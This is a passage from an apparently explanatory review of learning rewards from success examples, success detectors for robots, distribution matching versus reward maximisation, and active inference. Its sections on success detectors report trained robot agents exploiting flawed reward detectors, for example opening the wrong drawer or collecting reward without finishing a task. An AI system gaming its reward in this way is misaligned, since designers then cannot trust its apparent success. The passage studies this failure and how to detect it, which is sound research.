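A set of examples does not specify whether the agent should stay in a successful state or reach it once. Fu and colleagues let the designer choose by picking one of three queries. With ALL, the agent should succeed at every step, which suits balancing on a unicycle or keeping a car from colliding. With AT, it should succeed at one chosen step, such as the end of the episode. With ANY, it should succeed at least once.

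The table compares two agents over three steps. One stays near the goal, with a success probability of 0.5 at every step. The other takes a longer route but ends much closer to the goal.

| Success probability at each step | ALL | AT the last step | ANY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.9 | 0.919 |

The ALL column multiplies the three probabilities, and its logarithm is an ordinary sum of rewards. The ANY column is 1 minus the probability that the event never happens. To train an agent for ANY, Fu and colleagues use the recursion

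Qₜ = ln [pₜ + (1 − pₜ) exp(Qₜ₊₁)]

where pₜ is the probability of the event at step t and exp(Qₜ) is the probability that it happens at step t or later.

They tested the queries with handwritten event probabilities, so that classifier errors could not affect the result. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot had to reach a goal position. Its minimum distance from the goal was 0.97 under ANY and 2.01 under ALL, while the average distances were almost the same, at 1.35 and 1.33. The two ALL figures cannot describe the same episodes, since a minimum cannot be larger than an average. In Lobber, an arm throws a block at a target. The gap in minimum distance was smaller there, at 0.25 under ANY and 0.36 under ALL, and the averages were again close, at 0.61 and 0.59.

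ANY has a weakness when the probabilities come from a classifier, because the recursion treats every step as an independent chance of success. If the classifier gives a state a 0.1 probability of success, an agent that stays there for 50 steps gets a 99.5 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, even though staying in a state that is not a success cannot make it one.

### Results with learned probabilities

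Fu and colleagues then compared VICE with a fixed classifier whose examples of failure came from a random policy. They also trained an agent on the true signal, a reward of 1 inside a region around the goal and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the final distance from the goal under the ALL query, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
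| Maze, from images | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ant, a four-legged robot that crawls to a goal | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pusher, an arm that pushes an object, from images | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The ant started 3 metres from its goal, so it made almost no progress with the fixed classifier. Under the ANY query, it finished 3.93 metres away with that classifier, further than it had started, and 0.62 metres away with VICE. One would expect the ant to move away if it had found states the classifier wrongly accepts, but Fu and colleagues do not describe what it did.

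VICE also beat the true signal on Ant and Pusher. The true signal has no errors to correct, so VICE's advantage must be that its score is easier to learn from. Unlike the true signal, the score changes gradually as the agent nears the goal. On Pusher, VICE did about as well as a hand-written reward based on the distances between arm, object and goal, but that reward requires the object's position, which a robot with only a camera does not have.

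### Asking a person about high-scoring states

VICE was too slow and needed too many examples for most real robots. Singh and colleagues estimated that it needed millions of steps of experience. They adapted it to learn from stored experience as well as experience from the current policy, and success examples no longer had to include actions. They also let the program ask a person for help.

At fixed intervals, the program shows the person the state with the highest success score since the last question and asks whether it is a success. If the person says yes, the program adds it to the success examples; if no, nothing changes, because VICE already treats the agent's states as failures.

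The paper's introduction describes these questions as based on the classifier's uncertainty, but the method does not choose the most uncertain states. Singh and colleagues tried that and found it worked poorly. The agent is trained to reach high-scoring states, so the harmful errors are failures that score high. Asking about a borderline state is less likely to uncover such an error.

The method was tested on a real robot arm whose only input was camera images. The arm had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box, and put a book into an empty slot on a shelf. For each task, the method was given 80 examples of success. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

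| Task | Questions | Robot time | VICE with questions | Classifier with questions | VICE alone | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 25 | 90 minutes | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Cloth | 50 | 4 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Book | 75 | 3 hours | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The person judged at most about one state in 250. The fixed classifier failed on every task, and only the combination of VICE and questions succeeded on all three. Ten trials are few, but chance in the trials is unlikely to explain a gap between 0 and 100 per cent. The result also changes the role of the examples, which now get the robot started, while the person's answers correct what the classifier has wrongly learned from them.

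Singh and colleagues also tried a hand-written reward for the cloth task, based on how close the gripper was to its final position. The robot moved its gripper straight to that position and did not drape the cloth over the box. This robot was also at a disadvantage because it had no camera images, but no straight path would have completed the task.

### Predicting future success directly

VICE learns a score for each state, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then learns which actions lead to high scores later. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov combine these steps in a method called recursive classification of examples. It trains a single classifier C(s, a) to predict whether the agent will succeed if it takes action a in state s. The ratio C/(1 − C) stands for the discounted probability of future success.

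The difficulty is that nobody has labelled the agent's states with what will happen later. The method gets the missing labels from the classifier itself. For each recorded move from state s to state s′, the program picks the policy's next action in s′ and computes the classifier's ratio there,

w = C(s′, a′) / [1 − C(s′, a′)]

It then trains C(s, a) towards the label γw/(1 + γw), where γ is the discount factor. A classifier that outputs this label has a ratio C/(1 − C) of γw. For the success examples, the label is 1.

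Suppose γ = 0.9 and the robot can keep the task solved once it has solved it. The ratio in the solved state settles at 1. One step earlier, the label is 0.9/1.9 = 0.47, which gives a ratio of 0.9. Two steps earlier, the ratio is 0.81. Predictions of success spread backwards from the examples in this way, and the policy learns to choose the actions with the highest predictions. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that in small problems this method is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning on a reward that the program never computes.

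Recursive classification received 200 success examples for each of seven simulated manipulation tasks. In five, a robot arm opens a drawer, pushes a puck, lifts a puck, closes a box, or moves an object into a bin. In the other two, a robot hand opens a door or hammers in a nail. Recursive classification did best on all seven. None of the other methods, which included VICE, made any progress on the bin or hammer tasks. The strongest competitor was SQIL, an imitation method that gives a reward of 1 to the example states and 0 to all others, and it made progress only on the two easiest tasks.

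Recursive classification did about as well with 20 examples as with 200 when pushing the puck, and about as well with just one when opening the drawer.

However, these examples showed more than the outcome. In all five arm tasks, the program that generated them also placed the gripper on the object, which is a useful hint about how to do the task. The examples for lifting, for instance, show the puck already inside the gripper. For the door and the hammer, the examples came from the last 50 observations of recorded demonstrations, so somebody had already done the task. The experiments therefore give stronger support to the claim that an agent can learn from final states alone than to the claim that the person supplying them needs no skill.

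Three further tasks used camera images. In one, the arm had to reach a red object whose size changed in every episode, so it could not reproduce any success example exactly. Recursive classification learned this task faster than the other methods. It was also the only method to make progress on clearing an object off the table. For that task, Eysenbach and colleagues made the success examples by deleting the object from the simulated scene, so nobody had to clear the table.

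### What did not work

Eysenbach and colleagues also report that every method, including theirs, failed when they replaced the state descriptions in the seven manipulation tasks with images. In other image tasks that did succeed, an image-processing network with random weights worked at least as well as a trained one. They suspect that training the classifier on its own predictions breaks down when the input is complex, a known problem in other reinforcement learning methods.

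The classifier's outputs are also unreliable as probabilities, even when the resulting policy is good. Researchers usually take the smaller of two classifiers' predictions to guard against overestimates, but in the bin task the predictions were too low, and they had to take the larger. The method failed when they gave it states from throughout a demonstration, presumably because it then treated half-finished work as success. Adding known failures to the training data made no difference to hammering and made door opening worse.

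*Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples* (2024) addresses exploration with a method called VPACE. An agent that has only examples of the final state gets little guidance until it comes near one. VPACE therefore adds helper tasks, each with its own success examples, which the agent practises during training. This widens exploration, but the agent's estimates of future success can then grow without limit in unfamiliar states, so VPACE adds a penalty to hold them down. An agent can therefore still overrate unfamiliar states even without a separate reward classifier.

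### A single goal state or image

Some later methods need only one example. *Outcome-Driven Reinforcement Learning via Variational Inference* (Rudner, Pong and colleagues, 2021) trains an agent to reach a given goal state either at a fixed time, much as in VICE's AT query, or at an unknown time, which is closer to ANY. The method learns a model of where each action leads and derives the reward from it. When the time is fixed, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the last action leads to the goal state.

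In *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) train a network to distinguish states that followed an action in the agent's own experience from states drawn at random. The network's score then indicates how likely the action is to lead to a given goal, which can be an image. The method uses neither a hand-written reward nor a success classifier. As in Nasiriany and colleagues' work, one trained policy can pursue many goals.

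A single goal image shows only one way of finishing the task. In Singh and colleagues' bookshelf task, the shelf had more than one empty slot, and the robot usually chose the nearest. With a single goal image, it would have had to carry the book to the slot in the picture, wherever the robot started.

### Success detectors in 2025 and 2026

Success classifiers for individual tasks are still in use. *PAKT* (2026) trains robots on four assembly tasks, including inserting pegs and computer memory, and uses a separate classifier for each. The classifier takes images from a camera on the robot's wrist as input, and the agent gets a reward of 1 when the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise.

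Many newer systems replace these with one general detector, usually built on a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 such methods. The user can describe the task in words, with a goal image or with a demonstration. Developers still train many of these detectors on large collections of successful and failed robot trajectories, but the user no longer has to collect any.

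Examples of success can also be used just to speed up learning, while a separate reward defines the task. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) rewards an agent for staying close to its earlier successful trajectories and avoiding its unsuccessful ones. The paper proves that this doesn't change which policy is best in deterministic environments. The separate reward determines which trajectories count as successful, so the method wouldn't correct an error in that reward.

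General detectors often accept failures. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, gave five out of five to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it in the air above. The model gave only two out of five to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed. *VLAW* (2026) found that a vision-language model accepted too many failures when asked for a plain yes or no. Counting a trajectory as successful only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced the false positives.

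Agents exploit these errors during training, just as they exploited the older classifiers. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent learning to assemble a nut collected more and more reward from a vision-language model without completing the task. *SOLE-R1* (2026) found that training with general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini failed mainly in this way. Failures with its own detector, which was trained for robot tasks, more often came from a reward too flat or noisy to learn from.

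### Exploitation that rising success can hide

In those cases a designer would notice that the robot never succeeded. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found exploitation that is harder to notice. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with a reward from Robometer, a general detector whose training data include failures. The robot's success rate rose from 17 to 27 per cent, but the share of attempts in which it failed and opened the upper drawer instead also rose, from 14 to 25 per cent. When they trained on the simulator's true record of task completion, success rose to 31 per cent and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

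The effect also appeared on a real robot. Wrong-drawer failures made up 8 per cent of its attempts before training, 24 per cent after training with Robometer and 10 per cent after training on the true record. A different detector, RoboReward-8B, produced the same pattern in simulation.

Robometer had looked accurate beforehand because, given a random success and a random failure, it scored the success higher 85 per cent of the time. But in most failures the robot achieved little, and these are easy to recognise. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, the figure was 54 per cent, barely better than chance.

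Luo and colleagues explain the result by comparing average scores. Before training, successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average over all attempts was 0.32. Training makes a behaviour more frequent if it scores higher than the behaviours it can replace. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both scored well above average, so both became more frequent and replaced low-scoring attempts, even though the detector scored successes slightly higher.

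VICE's training loop should in principle correct this kind of error, because states with the wrong drawer open would soon appear among the failures. Luo and colleagues kept the detector fixed during training, which is natural for a general model that many users share, so it could not learn from the new policy's mistakes.

Newer and larger models have not solved the problem. Liang and colleagues tested 27 detectors on 1,117 videos of real robots, many of them showing failures or partial successes. The best detectors, including GPT-6.1 Sol, were good at comparing finished attempts. They picked the most complete one in at least three-quarters of cases, compared with less than half for random choice. They were much worse at tracking progress during a task. GPT-6.1 Sol detected only 24 per cent of setbacks when it saw frames from the whole video, and 36 per cent when it compared two frames at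 a time, with many false alarms. Placing an object in the wrong location was especially hard to detect, because a detector that does not check the instruction counts it as progress. None of the detectors could report that the camera had missed the decisive part of the scene.

Liang and colleagues conclude that the best detectors are good enough to select or filter finished attempts, but not to serve as a detailed reward during training. Selection only requires a detector to rank the attempts it is given, whereas training produces new behaviour and keeps whatever scores well.

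Luo and colleagues propose a test that a designer can run before training. The designer runs the initial policy, labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and compares the detector's average scores for the three groups. If the wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make those failures more common. The test's predictions were correct in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of them before training.

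They also found a fix that works in simulation. After each attempt, the program returns every object the instruction doesn't mention to its original place, renders the images again and has the detector score the new ones. Opening the wrong drawer then earns no reward, because the new images show it closed. On a task where the robot had to stack a particular cube, training on the original scores raised the rate of stacking the wrong cube from 20 to 69 per cent. Training on scores from the re-rendered images cut that rate to zero and raised the success rate from 19 to 82 per cent.

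A real scene cannot be re-rendered in this way, but a person can still label the attempts for the test by watching videos. In these studies, the test needed between 120 and 512 attempts, while a single training run produced 5,040.

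## The case for matching a distribution instead of maximising

When an agent trains on an imperfect score, it tends to settle on behaviour that scores higher than it should, as Luo and colleagues' robots did when they learned to open the wrong drawer. In a 2022 blog post, the researcher Beren Millidge proposed keeping the score but changing how the agent uses it. The agent should match a probability distribution computed from all the scores, instead of seeking the state with the highest score.

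### Millidge's argument

The first step turns the reward function R into a target distribution over states of the world. The usual conversion gives state x the probability

p(x) = exp(R(x)/T) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(R(x)/T) over all states, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The temperature T sets how sharply probability rises with reward. At T = 1, one more point of reward makes a state 2.7 times as probable. The agent predicts which states its actions will lead to, and chooses actions that bring this predicted distribution close to p.

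Millidge's main argument for matching is that a maximiser pursues only the highest-scoring state, and a state whose reward is too high by mistake is more likely to score highest. A matcher has to give every high-scoring state a non-negligible probability, so if many states are acceptable, one overrated state gets only part of the total.

The matcher aims for typical outcomes of the target, while the maximiser aims for its mode, the single most probable outcome. Suppose a room holds 20 objects, each of which can be in its proper place or in one of nine wrong places, and each misplaced object lowers the reward by 2 points. The most probable arrangement has everything in place. But the probability that a given object is out of place is 9e⁻²/(1 + 9e⁻²) = 0.55, so a typical arrangement has about 11 misplaced objects, and the perfectly tidy room comes up about once in eight million draws. Millidge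 regards this distance from the mode as a safeguard against errors in the reward, but if the reward is correct, the matcher leaves the room untidy for no benefit.

A second reason to match a distribution is that minimising KL(agent‖target) gives the agent an entropy bonus, with weight T here. Millidge observes that many imagined AI catastrophes have low entropy. The standard example is an AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips.

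Millidge also argues that the probabilistic form makes it easy to account for uncertainty about the reward, but an agent that maximises expected reward can account for it too. Suppose such an agent believes there is a 90 per cent chance that a state's score of 12 is a mistake and its true value is 0. The state's expected value is then 1.2, so the agent will prefer a state that certainly scores 10.

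Others have since blamed maximisation for related problems. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that trained agents tend to produce only a few outcomes because of the objective itself, and that a KL penalty counteracts this tendency without removing its cause. In *Sample, Don't Search*, Faria and Smith (2025) observe that longer searches for the answer a reward model scores highest often give worse answers, and they sample from a target distribution instead.

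### A numerical test

The table compares the two kinds of agent at T = 1, assuming that both can bring about any of the outcomes and that the matcher reproduces the target exactly.

| Outcomes and their scores | Maximiser | Matcher |
|---|---|---|
| 100 acceptable (10), one disaster (12) | Always the disaster | The disaster 6.9% of the time |
| 100 acceptable (10), one disaster (20) | Always the disaster | The disaster 99.5% of the time |
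| 100 acceptable (10), 10,000 poor (8) | Always acceptable | A poor outcome 93% of the time |

The first row is the case Millidge has in mind. The disaster is e² = 7.4 times as probable as any one acceptable outcome, but there are a hundred acceptable outcomes, so the probability of disaster is 7.4/107.4, or about 7 per cent. That is a large improvement on certainty, but it may still be too high for an irreversible disaster, because an agent that makes ten such independent choices has a 51 per cent chance of causing it at least once.

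In the second row, the same disaster has a score of 20, and the protection is almost gone. A single overrated outcome gets more than half the probability once its score is more than T ln N above the score of each of N acceptable outcomes. At T = 1, that margin is 4.6 points for a hundred acceptable outcomes and only 13.8 for a million. The disaster's actual severity doesn't affect any of these figures.

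The reward in the third row contains no error, since it ranks every poor outcome below every acceptable one. The maximiser does well, but the matcher fails because there are a hundred times as many poor outcomes as acceptable ones, and each is only 7.4 times less probable. Many real tasks have far more ways to do the job badly than to do it well. To reduce poor outcomes to about 1 per cent of the matcher's results, the designer would have to widen the score gap from 2 points to 9.2.

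Changing the temperature helps with one problem and worsens the other. Suppose all three kinds of outcome are possible at once, with the disaster at 12.

| Temperature | Acceptable | Poor | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6% | 97.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 6.8% | 92.6% | 0.5% |
| 0.434 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.25 | 3.2% | 0.1% | 96.7% |

No temperature gives an acceptable outcome more than a third of the time. With u = e^(2/T), the acceptable group has weight 100, and the other two groups have weights 10,000/u and u, which always add up to at least 200.

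A matcher's designer therefore has to get the size of the differences between rewards right, as well as their order. Doubling every reward leaves a maximiser's behaviour unchanged, but for a matcher it has the same effect as halving the temperature. The rule for converting rewards into probabilities matters too. The remedy in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* makes probability proportional to reward, without the exponential. Under that rule the disaster has a probability of 1.2 per cent at a score of 12 and 2 per cent at a score of 20, which is far safer. In the third row, though, the agent lands on a poor outcome 98.8 per cent of the time.

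### How large an error matching can absorb

Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove a precise version of the claim that matching protects against reward errors. Their agents maximise reward plus α times the entropy of the state distribution, which is the same as matching with temperature α. The theorem shows that this is also the best strategy against an adversary who may lower the rewards within a limit. With r(s) for the given reward, r̃(s) for the adversary's and S for the number of states, the limit is

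α ln [ (1/S) Σₛ exp((r(s) − r̃(s))/α) ] ≤ ε

where ε is the adversary's budget. Take 101 states, a budget of 1 and α = 1. The given reward could then be 1 point too high everywhere, or 5.2 points too high in a single state and correct elsewhere. As α grows, the limit comes to apply to the average error, so one state could be up to 101 points too high. As α shrinks towards zero, the limit applies to the largest error, and no state can be more than 1 point too high.

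The same policy is optimal for every budget, but the reward it guarantees falls by one point for each point of budget. Suppose the true reward for the disaster is −1,000, but the reward function assigns it 12. At α = 1, covering that error takes a budget of about 1,007, which makes the guarantee almost useless.

Ashlag and colleagues also report that the equivalence holds for errors in the reward but not for errors about how the environment responds to actions. For the latter, they obtain only a lower bound on performance. They also prove that an entropy bonus can make an agent arbitrarily worse when performance is judged mainly by its unluckiest runs. In one of their simulations, a robot trained on a manipulation task meets a new obstacle on the best route. The agent with the state-entropy bonus often goes round it because it has learned several routes, but this benefit shrinks when the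 agent has few trial runs from which to estimate its state distribution.

### Is high entropy a mark of a good world?

In Millidge's argument, entropy is a property of a distribution over possible outcomes, not of any single outcome. The distribution has zero entropy if a future full of paperclips is guaranteed, but also if a future in which every patient recovers is guaranteed. It has high entropy if it is spread evenly over a thousand different disasters.

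Living things also depend on low entropy in many respects. Lundh's (2026) review of the textbook *Active Inference: The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the book's example of a fish, which has to stay in water, a small subset of all the states it could be in. People must likewise keep their body temperature and heart rate within narrow ranges. An agent scored on entropy would do well by spreading patients' temperatures evenly over a wide range, even though most of those temperatures would be outside the range people need.

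Entropy also depends on how finely the designer describes the world. If the state records the position of every paperclip, there are an enormous number of paperclip worlds, and spreading probability over them gives high entropy. Suppose the description in the first row of the table distinguishes a hundred versions of the disaster, each scoring 12, while the acceptable outcomes stay as they are. The matcher's chance of disaster rises from 6.9 to 88 per cent, although nothing about the disaster has changed.

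Before the blog post, *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) compared minimising KL(agent‖target) with maximising only the average log-probability under the target, which it calls an evidence objective. On a target made of two bell curves, maximising the evidence objective produced a sharp spike at the higher peak, while minimising the KL divergence reproduced both curves almost exactly. The two objectives become identical when the target is a sharp peak, so matching does not prevent maximising behaviour if the designer specifies a single goal.

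Millidge and colleagues also acknowledge that matching can earn less reward than maximising. Suppose one lever wins 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent. A maximiser always pulls the better lever and wins 90 per cent of the time. An agent that chooses the levers in those proportions wins 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of the time. People often do the latter, which psychologists call probability matching, and Millidge and colleagues suggest that it follows from minimising a divergence. The extra exploration may make up for the lost reward if the environment is changing or has hidden structure.

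Their case for exploration rests on splitting the divergence into two terms. When observations o depend on hidden states x,

KL(agent‖target) = E[KL(p(o|x) ‖ target)] − information gain

where the information gain is how much the agent expects the observations to teach it about x. Lowering the divergence therefore seems to reward curiosity. But the left-hand side depends only on how often each observation occurs. If a coin toss and a useful experiment give the same spread of readings, they have the same divergence, because the first term on the right rises by exactly as much as the information gain. Entropy from noise counts for as much as entropy from discovery. An agent that is to prefer the experiment needs a further term in its objective, and active inference supplies one.

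### Active inference

Active inference is a theory of perception and action that grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work, and some researchers use it to build artificial agents. The agent has a generative model, which is a probabilistic model of how the world produces the agent's observations. It can reduce the mismatch between the model and the world by changing its beliefs or by changing the world. A preference distribution specifies the agent's goals, without a separate reward, by giving high probability to the states or observations the agent should bring about.

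To choose what to do, the agent gives each possible plan a total called the expected free energy. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, write it for each future step as

G = risk + ambiguity − novelty

The risk is KL(agent‖target). The target is the preference distribution P*, and the agent's distribution Q contains the probabilities the agent gives to being in each state at that step if it follows the plan. The ambiguity is how uncertain the observations would be even if the agent knew the state, so noisy observations count against a plan. The novelty is how much the agent expects to learn about how its environment works. The agent adds up G over the steps of each plan and gives plans with a lower total a higher probability, after allowing for how well each plan fits what the agent has observed.

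Whether the risk term gives active inference agents whatever protection matching gives depends on how they choose plans. If the environment is predictable, each plan leads to one known state, Q has no entropy, and the risk is −ln P*(s). The lowest-risk plan therefore leads to the most preferred state. Suppose one single-step plan leads to each outcome in the first row of the table. An agent that draws plans at random, with probability proportional to e^(−G), causes the disaster 6.9 per cent of the time, as a matcher would, while an agent that takes the most probable plan causes it every time. Millidge and colleagues likewise expect the objective to turn into the evidence objective as an agent masters a deterministic environment.

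According to *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024), the literature has several versions of expected free energy and no agreed definition from which the others can be derived. The usual notation also uses the same symbol for the observations the agent prefers and the observations its model predicts.

### The dark-room objection

Active inference is one of a family of theories in which organisms act to minimise surprise, defined as −ln p(o), where p(o) is the probability of an observation under the organism's model. Critics ask why such an organism does not find a dark, silent room and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) debate this puzzle in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, through a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

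Friston, the physicist, replies that surprise depends on the animal's model. Observations in a dark room vary little, but an animal whose model predicts light and activity will find the room very surprising and leave. Some animals have models that suit them to caves, and they stay there.

This reply explains why an animal would leave the dark room, but not why it would divide its time as its model predicts. Suppose the model gives light a probability of 0.9 and darkness 0.1. Each moment of darkness has a surprise of 2.3 and each moment of light 0.1, so the animal leaves the dark room. But if it cares only about average surprise, it should then stay in the light for ever, because that averages 0.1 per moment, while dividing its time as the model predicts would average 0.33. A maximiser of log-probability would also stay in the state its model rates as most likely. Friston can answer that models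 of a changing world predict change, so any unchanging room becomes surprising, but the model then has to contain the animal's whole way of life.

Thornton, the information theorist, sees a dilemma. If an agent may have any model, the principle is true by definition, but if it has no model beyond the raw frequencies of its sensations, the principle implies that it will seek out a dark room. Sun and Firestone (2020) make the same point in *The Dark Room Problem*. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will, then people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and no behaviour could count against the theory. Hunger doesn't solve the problem either. Sun and Firestone cite Klein's remark that hunger in a dark room is easy to predict: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". In *What do predictive coders want?* (2018), Klein argues that the proposed solutions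 either fail to fit the evidence or require impossible amounts of computation.

Two groups replied. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, hold that organisms have built-in optimistic predictions. A starving animal keeps predicting adequate blood sugar, and the persistent error drives it to look for food. Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, appeal to expected free energy. An agent that wants to avoid surprise over a long period has to learn about its surroundings first, so it will leave the room and accept more surprise for a while.

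Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, answer the first group by imagining a better-equipped room, with a nutrient drip, a thermostat and whatever else the body needs. Every built-in prediction comes true there, yet hardly anyone would want to stay. One can add predictions about friends and hikes, but which predictions count as optimistic depends on what the person wants, which the theory was supposed to explain. Pessimistic predictions are also a problem. Someone who expects to drink too much at a party may take less cash, but an agent that acts to fulfil its predictions should drink more. Sun and Firestone object to the second group that "long-term" could mean a day or a lifetime, and that finally taking a longed-for trip does little to improve a dying patient's future predictions.

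The dispute continues. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024) present the dark room as the main support for the view that predictions cannot replace desires. Lundh notes that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has recently repeated the objection. Lundh sides with Friston, on the grounds that people who enter a dark room turn on the light, but doubts that a bacterium's preferences can be beliefs about what is likely.

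The problem is less deep for a designer of artificial agents, who can write desires into the preference distribution, but writing down enough of them is still difficult in practice. A household robot whose preferences cover only its battery, its temperature and the condition of its motors can satisfy them by staying at its charging station, which is its version of the well-supplied room. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes the original problem in an artificial agent. Before giving the agent any task, the researchers have it prefer transitions that are certain according to its world model. Under the usual rule for choosing actions, the agent would stay where everything is predictable, so they adjust a scaling parameter to make it seek out what it does not yet know.

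### Four ways of writing the preferences

Torresan and colleagues found that researchers had paid hardly any attention to how a designer should write the preference distribution or how the choice affects an agent. They compared four ways of writing it, testing each in a three-by-three grid without obstacles. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the bottom right, which takes at least four moves. It knows which tile it is on but has to learn what its actions do. At the start of an episode it considers all 256 sequences of four moves, of which six lead to the goal. They trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

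The preferences differed in whether the goal was hard or soft and whether they used goal shaping. A hard goal puts nearly all the probability on one tile, while a soft goal spreads it over several, with more on tiles closer to the goal. Goal shaping gives the agent a different preference distribution for each step, together marking out a route, instead of using the same distribution throughout.

| Preferences | Reaching the goal | Learning about the grid |
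|---|---|---|
| Hard goals, with shaping | All ten agents in every episode from the eighth on | Mostly one route |
| Soft goals, with shaping | Slower, with occasional failures even after episode 17 | Mostly one route |
| Soft goal, no shaping | At least 60% of agents in most episodes, after a sharp drop around episode 50 | All six routes |
| Hard goal, no shaping | Much the same, with a smaller drop but slightly fewer successes overall | All six routes |

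Without shaping, the soft-goal agents spent 15 per cent of their time at the goal and the hard-goal agents 14.2 per cent. The maximum possible was 20 per cent, because the shortest route reaches the goal on the last of the five steps. With ten agents of each kind, the difference between the two groups is too small to establish that soft goals are better. The effect of shaping is much clearer, which is unsurprising, since the designer has told the agent the way, but the shaped agents learn less about the rest of the grid. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the unshaped agents would cope better if something blocked a route, though they did not test this.

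Success dropped sharply because, without shaping, the risk term led the agents to rate some plans that fail above plans that work. Suppose the preference distribution gives the goal 0.92 and each of the other eight tiles 0.01. A plan that the agent knows will work passes through three other tiles, each with a risk of ln(1/0.01) = 4.6, and then reaches the goal with a risk of 0.1, for a total of 13.9. For a plan it has hardly tried, the agent may consider all nine tiles equally likely at every step. The risk is then 1.9 per step, or 7.6 over the four steps, so the agent rates this plan above the one that works.

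This happens because a flat distribution is closer to a sharply peaked target, in KL(agent‖target), than a sharp peak in the wrong place is. Hard goals with shaping avoid it, since the preferences move along the route with the agent and the working plan has almost no risk at any step. Soft goals reduce it. The affected agents still succeeded most of the time because they added up the probabilities of all the plans that recommended each action and took the action with the highest sum, instead of following the single most probable plan. The mistake also partly corrects itself, since an agent that tries an unfamiliar plan finds out where it leads.

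A designer can write down a preference for every state in a grid of nine tiles, but rarely in a larger problem. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) reports that artificial agents have seldom worked from preferred observations, because these are hard to match when observations have many dimensions, as camera images do. Some researchers take the preferences from expert demonstrations, and others reuse the reward function that came with the environment. An agent can also learn preferences from its own experience. *Active inference* (2019) describes agents that start without clear preferences and come to prefer what they have regularly observed, and it counts an agent as successful if it settles into consistent behaviour. That may be a reasonable standard for a model of an organism, but a designer with a particular task in mind would also need that behaviour to accomplish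 the task.

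## The view that a target distribution is a reward in another form

On the deflationary view, a designer who decides how much more probable one state should be than another is making the same decision as one who decides how much more reward it should earn. Replacing a reward function with a target distribution would therefore change the notation but not the risk of error.

### One preference written in four ways

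A designer might give a household robot a reward of 5 for being in the kitchen, 3 for the hall and 0 for the study. Nasiriany and colleagues point out that any reward function like this, which depends only on the state, has an equivalent goal distribution, p(s) = exp(r(s))/Z. This is Millidge's conversion with T = 1. Because ln p(s) = r(s) − ln Z, and ln Z is the same in every state, an agent that maximises the average of ln p(s) prefers the same policies as one that maximises the average reward. If the reward also depends on actions, the designer can include the latest action in the state.

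Fu and colleagues interpret a reward as the log-probability of an event, such as the task being complete. A log-probability cannot exceed 0, so they first shift the rewards to make the highest one 0. johnswentworth translates utilities into code lengths. An efficient code uses −log₂ p(s) bits to describe a state s, so probable states take fewer bits than improbable ones. In a code designed for a world that probably contains a house, a pile of lumber takes more bits to describe than a finished house, so building the house shortens the description.

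| Room | Reward | Probability of the event | Target probability | Code length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 5 | 1 | 0.876 | 0.19 |
| Hall | 3 | 0.135 | 0.119 | 3.08 |
| Study | 0 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 7.40 |

An agent goes to the kitchen whether it maximises the reward, maximises either log-probability or minimises the code length. Mistakes in the reward also carry over to the target. If the designer had accidentally given the study 6 points, the target would put 71 per cent of its probability there.

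Success examples can also amount to a reward. In small problems, Eysenbach and colleagues prove, the average updates of recursive classification are those of value iteration, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on a reward that the program never computes:

r(s) = (1 − γ) P(success | s)

By Bayes' rule, P(success | s) is the overall success rate times the share of state s among the examples, divided by its share among all the states the person visited. The method assumes that the person visited each state as often as it occurs in the robot's data.

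Suppose that 90 per cent of the examples show a mug on a coaster and 10 per cent, included by mistake, show it on the floor. The coaster state makes up 1 per cent of the robot's data and the floor state 0.1 per cent, and the overall success rate is 1 per cent. Under the hidden reward, the probability of success is then 0.9 × 0.01/0.01 = 0.9 for the coaster and 0.1 × 0.01/0.001 = 1 for the floor. The mistaken examples therefore make the floor the best state, at least until the robot has put enough mugs there to raise that state's share of the data.

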